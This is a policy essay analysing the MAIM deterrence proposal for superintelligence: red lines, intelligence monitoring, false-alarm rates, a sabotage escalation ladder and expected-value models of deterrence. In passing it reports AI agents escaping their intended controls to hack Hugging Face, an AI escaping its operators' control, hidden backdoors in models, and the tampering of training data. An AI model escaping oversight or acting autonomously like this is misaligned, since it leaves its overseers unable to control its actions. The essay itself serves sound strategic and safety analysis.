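The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a government knows when it is attacking another country's grid, even if it doesn't know how the victim will respond. American policy on Taiwan similarly leaves the American response uncertain, but not what counts as an invasion. With AI research, it is unclear what counts as a provocation. A company that automates a little more of its work each month may not know that it is doing anything a foreign government objects to. Courts can settle disagreements about what is "reasonable", but rival superpowers have no court that both would obey.

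If all other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja would let early, mild sabotage serve as the warning. But in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, Abecassis saw the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. A few exercises prove little about real governments, but they suggest that mild sabotage could become a routine part of AI research. A victim used to constant interference would have no reason to read one more incident as a warning.

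The plan for making the line clearer is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but Abecassis objects that a threat tied to a line nobody can monitor has little force, and that monitoring the line properly would require the inspections. The plan could still work, because a government could begin with what its spies already see. But the threat would be weakest at the start, when it is needed to get the first concessions.

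### Earlier lines at chip factories and data centres

Abecassis would set the trigger for sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. The aim would then be to prevent advanced AI altogether rather than stop it at the last stage. His essay opens with a similar proposal from 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

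Physical lines meet Abecassis's conditions better. Chip factories and big data centres are hard to hide, and a government can set numerical limits on them. Physical lines also lengthen the breakout time, because a state that starts building a forbidden data centre still has to finish it, fill it with chips and train a model. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, but they would rely on better transparency to enforce them.

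The main difficulty with an early line is that the United States and China crossed it long ago, so a threat would have to compel them to dismantle data centres instead of deterring a new step. Abecassis asks why governments have not yet gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects. Perhaps they don't yet consider the danger great enough, in which case they would be unlikely to risk a war over a chip factory. An early line would also forbid much harmless and profitable work, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

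A limit on computing power would also have to be lowered regularly. If better software lets a company do the same work with fewer chips, a data centre that was once too small to matter becomes dangerous. A government could set the limit very low from the start, but rivals would find that even harder to accept.

### What intelligence services could see

Without inspectors, a government would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages, hackers and informants. These methods have worked for nuclear weapons partly because a nuclear explosion leaves physical traces. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive samples that British and American weather aircraft collected in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they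 saw more evidence. The arrival of superintelligence will probably leave no such trace, and governments may recognise it only gradually.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM could work, but only if states become much better at observing one another.

Rivals' intelligence services can count chips, data centres and computing power, but AI progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are harder to observe. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on the model than American companies spent on their leading models, and attributed the savings partly to advances in algorithm design. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the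 model had surprised them.

Observers failed to predict DeepSeek's release, but the model didn't stay secret for long because the company published it. A state hiding a recursion would publish nothing. But a recursion that used thousands of AI systems as researchers would need a lot of chips, so counting chips might reveal more about a recursion than it did about DeepSeek.

Chips can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and that American officials mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. The same data centre can serve customers in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. Analysts might be able to estimate its power use from satellite images, but they could not see what the power was for.

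Arnold also worries that progress will come in sudden bursts, so that a laboratory makes a breakthrough and uses it before rivals understand what has happened. Anthropic's acceleration gives some idea of how long it can take to notice faster progress. METR dates the faster pace from about October 2025 but published its estimate in November 2026, by which time Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. A good spy might have noticed sooner, but any estimate of a trend takes time because a few good months can be chance. The faster the trend, the more progress a laboratory makes while rivals wait for more data.

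Research is also spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some with several sites, and a few more in Europe. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is lax and American society is open. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate, although many of them release their models openly. This imbalance matters because MAIM assumes that each side can see when the other has crossed the line. If only China could see this, the United States could not make a credible threat of sabotage.

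Dispersal probably does less to hide a recursion than to hide AI research in general. A good idea can come from a small office anywhere, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development still takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. That would leave spies with a few dozen sites to watch, at least until the hardware gets cheaper.

The remaining problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself provoke a crisis. The superpowers tolerated a certain amount of spying during the Cold War, but some botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. The information a spy needs to judge a rival's AI progress is also often the same information a competitor would need to copy it. Anthropic, for example, said its redactions of METR's report were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A government that catches a foreign spy inside an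 AI company therefore can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the research or to steal it.

Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, perhaps with the help of AI-generated propaganda. Companies may exaggerate theirs, especially when they are about to sell shares, so a rival's analysts would have to allow for both understatement and exaggeration.

Outsiders can currently learn a great deal from public sources. Anthropic's warning to investors was public, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released with a "High" rating for self-improvement, and AP (2026) reported METR's findings the day they appeared. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on self-improvement still comes from the laboratories themselves. The laboratories can be this open because admitting to rapid progress has so far brought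 them attention and investment. If it brought foreign sabotage instead, they would have good reason to stop disclosing it, and rivals would find it harder to tell whether a project had crossed the red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They agree that both could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. But they think MAIM reduces the danger by encouraging states to discuss red lines and open their projects to one another.

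This reply is fair if states would attack one another's projects anyway, because clearer lines and better information could then only help. It is less convincing if they wouldn't. A government that has promised sabotage may feel obliged to act on a mistaken judgment of its rival's research, when the same mistake would do little harm if it had no plans to attack. The reply also doesn't make the line any easier to see. Arnold's four problems could still prevent MAIM from working even if they are common to every race.

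### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if few rivals had crossed the line. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has started a recursion. If the rival has, the government's analysts will raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, they will still raise it 10 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they aren't especially pessimistic. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be as follows:

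| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has crossed the line | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rival has not crossed the line | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The analysts raise 135 alarms, and 40 of them are correct. The chance that a given alarm is right is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30,

or about 30 per cent. More than two-thirds of the alarms concern rivals that have done nothing forbidden, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack the wrong project. Silence is more reliable. When the analysts raise no alarm, the chance that the rival has crossed the line is only about 1 per cent.

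Better detection would hardly make alarms more reliable. If the analysts caught every recursion but still raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time, about 34 per cent of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, with detection still at 80 per cent, would raise that figure to 81 per cent. For this purpose, learning what a data centre is doing is more useful than finding a few more.

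Repeated assessments make a false alarm more likely. If analysts have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent rival in each review, and their mistakes are independent, they have a 65 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten reviews.

As AI takes over more research, governments will presumably start with a suspicion above 5 per cent. If they started at 20 per cent, an alarm would be right about two-thirds of the time. But the same trend makes innocent projects look more like recursions. If that raised the false alarm rate to 30 per cent, an alarm would be right only 40 per cent of the time.

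A government could wait for a second alarm from an independent source. With the original figures, the second alarm would raise the chance that the rival has crossed the line from 30 to about 77 per cent. The two sources could be, for example, an informant inside the company and a measurement of the data centre's power use. If both alarms came from the same report of a large chip purchase, the second would add almost nothing.

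## What sabotage could do to an AI project

Once a government believes a rival has crossed its red line, it has to choose an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the options from mild to severe on an escalation ladder, which lets each side see what comes next. The rungs in this table are theirs, and the delays are rough estimates based on other sources.

| Rung | Purpose | Visibility | Plausible delay |
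|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the project is doing and where it is weak | Hidden unless the victim catches the spy | None |
| Covert sabotage | Spoil the training of a model | Resembles ordinary faults | Days to months |
| Overt cyberattack | Put a data centre or its power supply out of action | Obvious, though the attacker may stay unknown | Weeks to a year |
| Strikes on data centres or power plants | Destroy the hardware | Obvious to the whole world | Six months to several years |
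| Wider hostilities | Destroy many sites, or threaten things unrelated to AI | Obvious, and close to war | Years |

### Climbing the ladder

Spies who read a company's messages or get into its offices don't slow it down, but they show a government what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues class the theft of a model's weights with covert sabotage, one step of escalation above spying. Theft narrows the gap between the two countries without damaging anything.

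Theft could also make a short delay much more valuable. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, describe a scenario that they and the security professionals they interviewed consider quite possible. In it, China notices that an American company is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and secretly sabotages the company's remaining work while Chinese companies finish the job. A delay of a few months might be enough for them to finish first.

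In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often. Nobody can predict the results of a training run very well even when nothing is wrong, so a disappointing model might not arouse suspicion. The delay depends mostly on how long the engineers take to notice the problem. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the developer regularly saves copies of the model. If the engineers notice ten days after the problem began, they can return to the last good copy and lose about ten days, but they may lose all 100 if they notice only at the end.

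Abecassis expects developers to discover sabotage early, because they track a model's performance closely throughout training. This monitoring should catch a model that is learning badly, but it may miss one that performs well and also contains something harmful. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, warns of attacks in which AI systems seem to work normally while malicious code spreads through the infrastructure beneath them. Delaney suggests that China could simply claim to have planted a back door, a hidden flaw that lets an outsider interfere with a model. The American government might then be unable to trust the model for military work until someone had checked it.

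A government could also use public opinion to slow construction. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, suggests that foreign information campaigns could amplify local opposition to data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them.

At the next rung, hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, or delete the project's code. The victim knows that somebody has attacked it, so the attack can also serve as a warning. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an estimate by Harris and Harris that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Harris and Harris redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the figure or tell whether the attack would be digital or physical.

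The long delay is plausible because buyers may wait years for some critical spare parts. China makes many of the critical parts, and Harris and Harris expect it to delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. If China carried out the sabotage, it could therefore prolong the repairs without attacking again.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes on data centres "likely unnecessary", but include them as an option in case cyberattacks fail. A strike on a power plant might delay a project longer than a strike on a data centre. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new AI data centre can be running in a year, while the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade.

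Delaney's list of possible attacks includes some that don't fit neatly on the ladder. A government might hire criminals to damage a data centre, a physical attack like a missile strike but as hard to trace as a hack. It might also assassinate leading AI researchers, though this would presumably delay the research less as AI takes over more of it.

On the top rung, a state moves from denial to punishment by attacking many data centres at once or threatening targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's most extreme case is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the country. He thinks this would set AI back by years. It would also cripple much of the rest of the economy and start the kind of war that the ladder is supposed to prevent.

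### Drone strikes on data centres in 2026

The best evidence on physical attacks comes from two wars. In early 2026, the day after the United States and Israel carried out their opening strikes on Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had not said when it would finish repairs, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a news report from Dubai.

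Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost their data permanently. Amazon divides each region into several availability zones, groups of data centres that can take over from one another. According to *Облако оказалось физическим* (Antipov, 2026), the strikes did more damage than even several zones could absorb.

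The strikes may also have delayed a project they didn't hit. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of an enormous data centre complex planned in the United Arab Emirates. By September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, though the war may not be the only reason.

In October 2026, drones reportedly sent by Ukraine attacked Yandex, one of Russia's largest internet and cloud companies. The first strike shut down its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved the centre's work to other sites, but that its network connectivity fell to about 70 per cent of normal. The next strike left a 63-megawatt campus at Kaluga partly offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Within a week, the drones had reportedly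 damaged three of the company's five data centres (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*). The German trade report *Offline* (2026) adds that the strikes affected important AI infrastructure.

These attacks show that drones can disable a modern data centre, and that a damaged one can stay offline for more than six months. They are weaker evidence of how long an AI project would be delayed. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and Yandex moved its own work, so the users didn't have to wait for the repairs. The Gulf repairs may have been slow because the war continued, which gave Amazon little reason to hurry expensive equipment back to the same place.

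The attackers were also already at war with the country they struck or with one of its allies. Barnett and Scher observe that sabotage has usually happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. The attacks on Amazon and Yandex don't show that either country would destroy the other's data centres in peacetime.

### Why AI projects look vulnerable

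A frontier AI project needs sites that are too large to hide. The complex planned in the Emirates would use 5 gigawatts, about 80 times as much as the Kaluga campus. AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, so an attacker could also disrupt the supply of replacements.

Security inside American companies has been poor. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a vulnerability that colleagues had reported internally but the company had left open for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. They also heard of two attacks on the data centres of major American technology companies. The attackers stole intellectual property in one attack, and in the other unsuccessfully targeted a component whose failure would have shut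 the whole site for months. Harris and Harris name neither the companies nor most of their informants, so these cases are weaker evidence than the drone strikes.

Burying a data centre would help protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival would have years to sabotage the construction.

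Better digital security is more practical but also has a drawback. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center that companies could build with today's technology to run finished models. Its limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make research there awkward.

### Cutting off the electricity

Stopping an AI project by attacking its electricity supply may be harder than it seems. In a Brown University study, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) considered whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They concluded that officials could not legally do it fast enough, and called disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

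The authorities might not know which computers the AI was using. If a data centre lost its connection to the grid, its own generators might keep it running, as backup power did for data centres in two recent events.

Data centres in Virginia have quickly switched to their own power several times. According to the blog MishTalk, about 70 left the grid when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did so after another failure in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, data centres using 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

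In the earlier cases, demand fell so suddenly that the operator had to act quickly to protect the grid. An attack on a power line could therefore cause more trouble for the surrounding region than for the data centres, which have their own generators. The American government already relies on these generators. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary let grid operators tell data centres to switch them on, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026).

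The Brown study concerns American authorities acting at home, so only some of its findings apply to foreign sabotage. A saboteur doesn't need a court order, for example. The study also looks at AI systems already in use, which can run on smaller and less visible sites than those needed for training. A foreign government would find a large training site more easily, but the generators could keep it running without grid power for as long as they had fuel. An attacker who wanted a delay of months would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

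### Whether sabotage would stop a project or slow it

Abecassis doubts that any of these attacks could do more than slow AI development. Developers can restart from saved copies. Their hardware is spread over many sites, varies between them and may belong to several companies, so a single cyberweapon would probably not reach all of it before someone switched off the rest. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

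In the tabletop exercises he describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, secret sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development altogether in an exercise. These results are useful evidence of how players choose to act, but only weak evidence of what sabotage can achieve, because the damage in an exercise depends on the rules and the judgement of the people running it. They know no better than anyone else how long a real project would take to recover.

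Saved copies protect the results of past training if the developer keeps them far from the originals. Amazon lost data whose backups were in the same region. But a copy is little use without chips to run it on, so destroying hardware could delay a project much longer than corrupting a training run.

A project would also suffer more from losing chips once AI had taken over the research. Cotra's square-root formula for labour and computing power gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an attack destroys half of a company's chips. If people do the research, the labour remains and only the computing power halves, so progress continues at

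√(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

of its earlier speed. In an intelligence recursion the researchers themselves run on chips, so both quantities halve, and progress falls to

√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

If the attack destroys nine-tenths of the chips, the figures are 32 and 10 per cent. The company could reduce the loss by taking chips from its customers. A recursion would still be more exposed to this kind of attack than an ordinary laboratory, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' choice of target.

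To stop a project, an attacker would have to do damage as fast as the developer could repair it. Attacks that halted work for one month in every four would only stretch a year's work to sixteen months. Developers may also find it easier to withstand attacks over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for deterrence over racing, predicts that better algorithms, accumulating hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for frontier AI.

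Whether a delay is long enough depends on what the saboteur wants. A six-month delay could have let China catch up, if Wildeford and Delaney were right about the size of the American lead in 2025. It might also give two governments time to negotiate. But a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether would gain only six months and would probably have to attack again.

### AI as a saboteur and as a defender

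Most of these assessments date from 2025, before AI became this good at finding software flaws. By August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to ARI. A year earlier, AI models were finding them in single and double digits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI models already strain existing defences, especially when they can use tools and act on their own.

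The same skill lets a defender find and repair flaws in its own code before an attacker finds them. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and installing a repair everywhere takes longer than writing it. ARI describes hospitals and utilities racing to patch newly discovered vulnerabilities. Even an AI company that protects its own software perfectly still depends on power companies that may be slower. In the short run, AI probably helps saboteurs most on the third rung, where they attack cooling and power.

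Over a longer period, the advantage may shift to the target. A company close to superintelligence will have better AI than almost anyone else, and can use it for defence before releasing it. Cyberattacks would then become less effective as the project became more dangerous. This is a problem for MAIM, which saves sabotage for the last stage. A rival that had stolen the company's latest model would be at less of a disadvantage. Better software would also not stop a drone, so a government whose cyberattacks no longer worked might turn to physical attacks.

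AI also makes it harder to establish who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Since then, AI has broken into a company without anyone ordering it to. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI agents found vulnerabilities in Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and hacked it autonomously. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the agents had escaped their intended controls and worked together.

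Investigators who find an intruder in a data centre must now consider the possibility that no government sent it. This uncertainty would make it easier for a state to hide its sabotage by blaming a runaway AI. It could also lead a government that expects sabotage to retaliate against a rival for a break-in that nobody ordered.

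## Whether the threat would deter, and when it would provoke an attack

A government that can sabotage a rival's AI project may still fail to deter the rival, which might think superintelligence is worth the risk, or that it would lose just as much by giving the project up. The threat could also do harm if the government that made it attacked on weak evidence. Two simple models, one for each side's decision, show what these outcomes depend on. Their figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the value of superintelligence or how much harm a war over it would do.

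### When a state would race anyway

Imagine a state deciding whether to start a project that crosses a rival's red line. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *G* the gain if the project succeeds, *C* the extra cost of sabotage to the state, and *A* the value of holding back. The extra cost is whatever the state suffers beyond losing the project, such as damage to its power grid. Zero on this scale is the position of a state that has lost its project but suffered no other harm. The state races if

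(1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *C* > *A*.

With *G* = 100 and *s* = 0.8, racing is worth 20 − 0.8*C*. If holding back is worth nothing, the threat deters only if *C* exceeds 25. If holding back is worth 15, because the rival holds back too, *C* need only exceed 6.25. The table gives the extra cost needed for other values of *s*.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra cost needed if holding back is worth 0 | Extra cost needed if holding back is worth 15 |
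|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 325 |
| 50% | 100 | 70 |
| 80% | 25 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 11 | None |

The model assumes that governments care only about the average result. At *s* = 0.8 and with no extra cost, the state can choose between a certain 15 and, if it races, a one-in-five chance of 100. Racing has the higher average, but a cautious government might well take the 15. Abecassis thinks that such caution could make MAIM more effective than an expected-value calculation suggests. But he adds that fear or ambition could lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse, and that a government might let its companies continue because it worried that interfering would lose the country its lead.

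### Whether sabotage costs more than giving up

In their 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is about as much as it would lose to sabotage. In the model, *A* and *C* are then both zero, so racing is worth (1 − *s*) × *G*, which is more than zero unless sabotage is certain to work. Even if sabotage had a 99 per cent chance of success, the state would gain 1 on average by racing.

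The objection is right about a threat against all AI development, but it is less convincing about a threat against an intelligence recursion. A state that avoids recursion can keep the rest of its AI industry and save the money the forbidden project would have cost. A state that goes ahead may lose both the industry and the money, since an attack on a data centre also harms the centre's ordinary customers. Holding back is therefore probably better for the state than losing the project to sabotage.

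How much a state gains from restraint depends on its rival. It gains little if the rival carries on and wins. Abecassis considers the arrangement highly unstable because he doubts that the United States or China would be content with possible inferiority. A government that suspects its rival of continuing in secret will put *A* close to zero, even if the rival has stopped. Inspections could therefore make a state easier to deter even if they did not improve the threat itself.

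### From denial to punishment

The model also helps to explain Abecassis's claim that MAIM would slide from denial into punishment. He expects sabotage only to delay a project, so he doubts it would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world. The saboteur would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

In the table, if holding back is worth nothing to a country, the extra loss needed to deter it rises from 25 to 400 as the chance of stopping its project falls from 80 to 20 per cent. A loss of 400 is four times the value of success. Destroying chips could hardly do a country that much harm, so the saboteur would have to threaten its wider economy or its population.

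The move to punishment matters because strategists often consider credible threats of denial more stable and less likely to escalate than threats of punishment. Threats of very large punishment are also less credible. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed over the past decade to carry out threats of retaliation.

The model counts the extra loss only when the project fails. If the saboteur could punish the state whether or not the project succeeded, an extra loss of 80 would be enough to deter it at *s* = 0.2, instead of 400. But a saboteur can't count on being able to punish a state that succeeds, because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it.

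A delay amounts to failure if the rival uses the time to catch up, because the delayed state then loses its chance of dominance. In that case, sabotage works as well as destroying the project would. But if both sides sabotage each other, both slow down and neither catches up. An attack that could deter a state when only one side uses it could therefore have little effect when both do.

### Slowing or redirecting a race

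Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a state races despite it. Rivals can direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones.

A small extension of the model shows how this could work. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 to the state, and a slower project supervised by people would be worth 60. Without a threat, the state chooses the recursion. If sabotage would stop a recursion 80 per cent of the time but the slower project only 20 per cent, the expected value of the recursion falls to 20 and that of the slower project to 48, so the state switches to the slower project. The race continues in a less dangerous form, and the saboteur has not had to threaten any punishment.

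Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research. If it did so while ignoring warnings and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions were hostile and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

Redirecting the race is the most persuasive part of this reply, because it can work even if sabotage isn't very effective. But the saboteur has to tell the two kinds of project apart. If its spies confused them, and sabotage stopped either one half the time, the recursion would be worth 50 and the slower project 30, so the state would go back to the recursion.

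The argument about protection is weaker. A company may guard its models only to stop criminals from stealing them, so good security is poor evidence of hostile intentions. The "sober next steps" presumably include more severe attacks, which would bring back the slide towards punishment.

### When a rival would attack

The government making the threat has its own decision to take. Let *p* be the chance that its rival is about to win, *L* the loss it would suffer if the rival won, and *K* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. If the attack is sure to work, the government gains by attacking when *p* × *L* > *K*, or

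*p* > *K* / *L*.

With *K* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, a suspicion of 1 per cent is enough to prompt an attack. A government that attacked whenever its suspicion reached exactly 1 per cent would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Its policy would still be sensible by its own estimates, because it would consider the real danger 100 times as bad as a mistaken attack.

The threshold depends on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes RAND's finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be rapid and the winner's lead to last. In the model, all these beliefs raise *L*.

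Doubt about the technology has the opposite effect. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptic could see everything inside an American laboratory and still think *p* was close to zero. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* warns that uncertainty might make leaders more eager to act before it is too late, or less willing to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

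The 1 per cent threshold also assumes that a government has to attack now or never. Often it could wait and learn more. Suppose that a month's wait would settle the matter, and that a rival that really is close to winning has a 5 per cent chance of doing so within the month. Attacking now costs 10. Waiting costs, on average,

*p* × (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10) = 59.5*p*,

because the government either loses the race or attacks a month later. Waiting is better unless *p* exceeds about 17 per cent. If the rival had a 50 per cent chance of winning within the month, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. A short breakout time therefore does much more than make detection difficult. It removes the main reason for a frightened government to wait for better evidence.

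Governments can also act quickly on bad information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an incident that spring, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report misleadingly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident suggests that the false alarms in the earlier calculation could lead to military preparations before anyone had checked them properly, although it didn't involve sabotaging AI, and ships are easier to inspect than training runs.

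### What nuclear retaliation changes

*K* is much higher when the target is a nuclear power, because an attack could start a nuclear war. If the harm from such a war were also 1,000, and an attack had a 10 per cent chance of starting one, *K* would rise from 10 to 110. The government would then need a suspicion of 11 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, before attacking. If the chance of nuclear war were 50 per cent, the government would need a suspicion of 51 per cent.

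Different attacks carry different risks. Mueller observes that a state could hardly bomb American data centres anonymously, but that some attacks would be too subtle or limited to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure beforehand where the limit lies. Subtle attacks are also less likely to do enough damage. To allow for this, the threshold can be divided by the chance that the attack works, again with invented figures and *L* = 1,000:

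| Attack | Cost of attacking | Chance that it works | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Missile strike with a 10% risk of nuclear war | 110 | 80% | 14% |
| Missile strike with a 50% risk of nuclear war | 510 | 80% | 64% |

The tampering usually fails, but it takes so few resources that a government would try it even on very weak evidence. Mueller argues more generally that when an attack requires almost no resources, even a tiny chance of success may not discourage the attacker. Nuclear weapons probably protect a data centre much better from missiles than from hackers.

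Retaliation in kind may add little to *K*. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States could destroy Chinese ones, but a state that is behind in the race has less to lose. Mueller thinks such a state might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy its rival's more valuable ones.

If neither side backs down, the outcome may depend on how much each cares. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. The states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more. A government that feared for its survival might therefore outbid one that mainly wanted economic growth. But if both thought that superintelligence would decide their survival, both would accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

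Raising *K* also weakens deterrence. In the first model, sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. If fear of nuclear war made the saboteur attack only half the time, that chance would fall to 40 per cent. If holding back were worth nothing, the extra loss needed to deter the project would then rise from 25 to 150. The prospect of nuclear retaliation thus prevents some mistaken attacks but also encourages states to race.

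A government could try to restore its credibility by promising publicly to attack, so that backing down would embarrass it. If breaking the promise would cost it 60 and *K* = 110, it would now attack at a suspicion of 5 per cent, because attacking would cost only 50 more than doing nothing. Its threat would be easier to believe, but it would also be more likely to attack a harmless project.

### Fear of being attacked first

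A government might also attack because it expects an attack itself. Let *f* be the chance that the rival is about to strike, and *D* the damage that the government could avoid by striking first. It then attacks when

*p* × *L* + *f* × *D* > *K*.

With *K* = 110, *L* = 1,000 and *p* at 5 per cent, fear of losing the race isn't enough to justify an attack. But if striking first would save the government 200, it would attack once it put the chance that the rival was about to strike, *f*, above 30 per cent. Its preparations to attack would raise the rival's estimate of *f*, so two governments that would both prefer to do nothing could frighten each other into attacking.

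Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected something like this. Mazarr quotes their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act, unlike a state that relies on nuclear retaliation.

Efforts to calm a crisis can also be misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis. The mistake would be at least as easy to make about cyber forces, because their preparations are harder to observe than those of ships and aircraft.

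On the other hand, striking first might not help much. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the rival's missiles or stop its hackers from working elsewhere, so the rival could still sabotage the attacker's projects. *D* may therefore be small at present. It would grow if armed forces came to depend on AI in a few large data centres to plan and carry out attacks, because disabling those data centres would then protect the attacker as well as slow its rival.

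Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself rather than on MAIM. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

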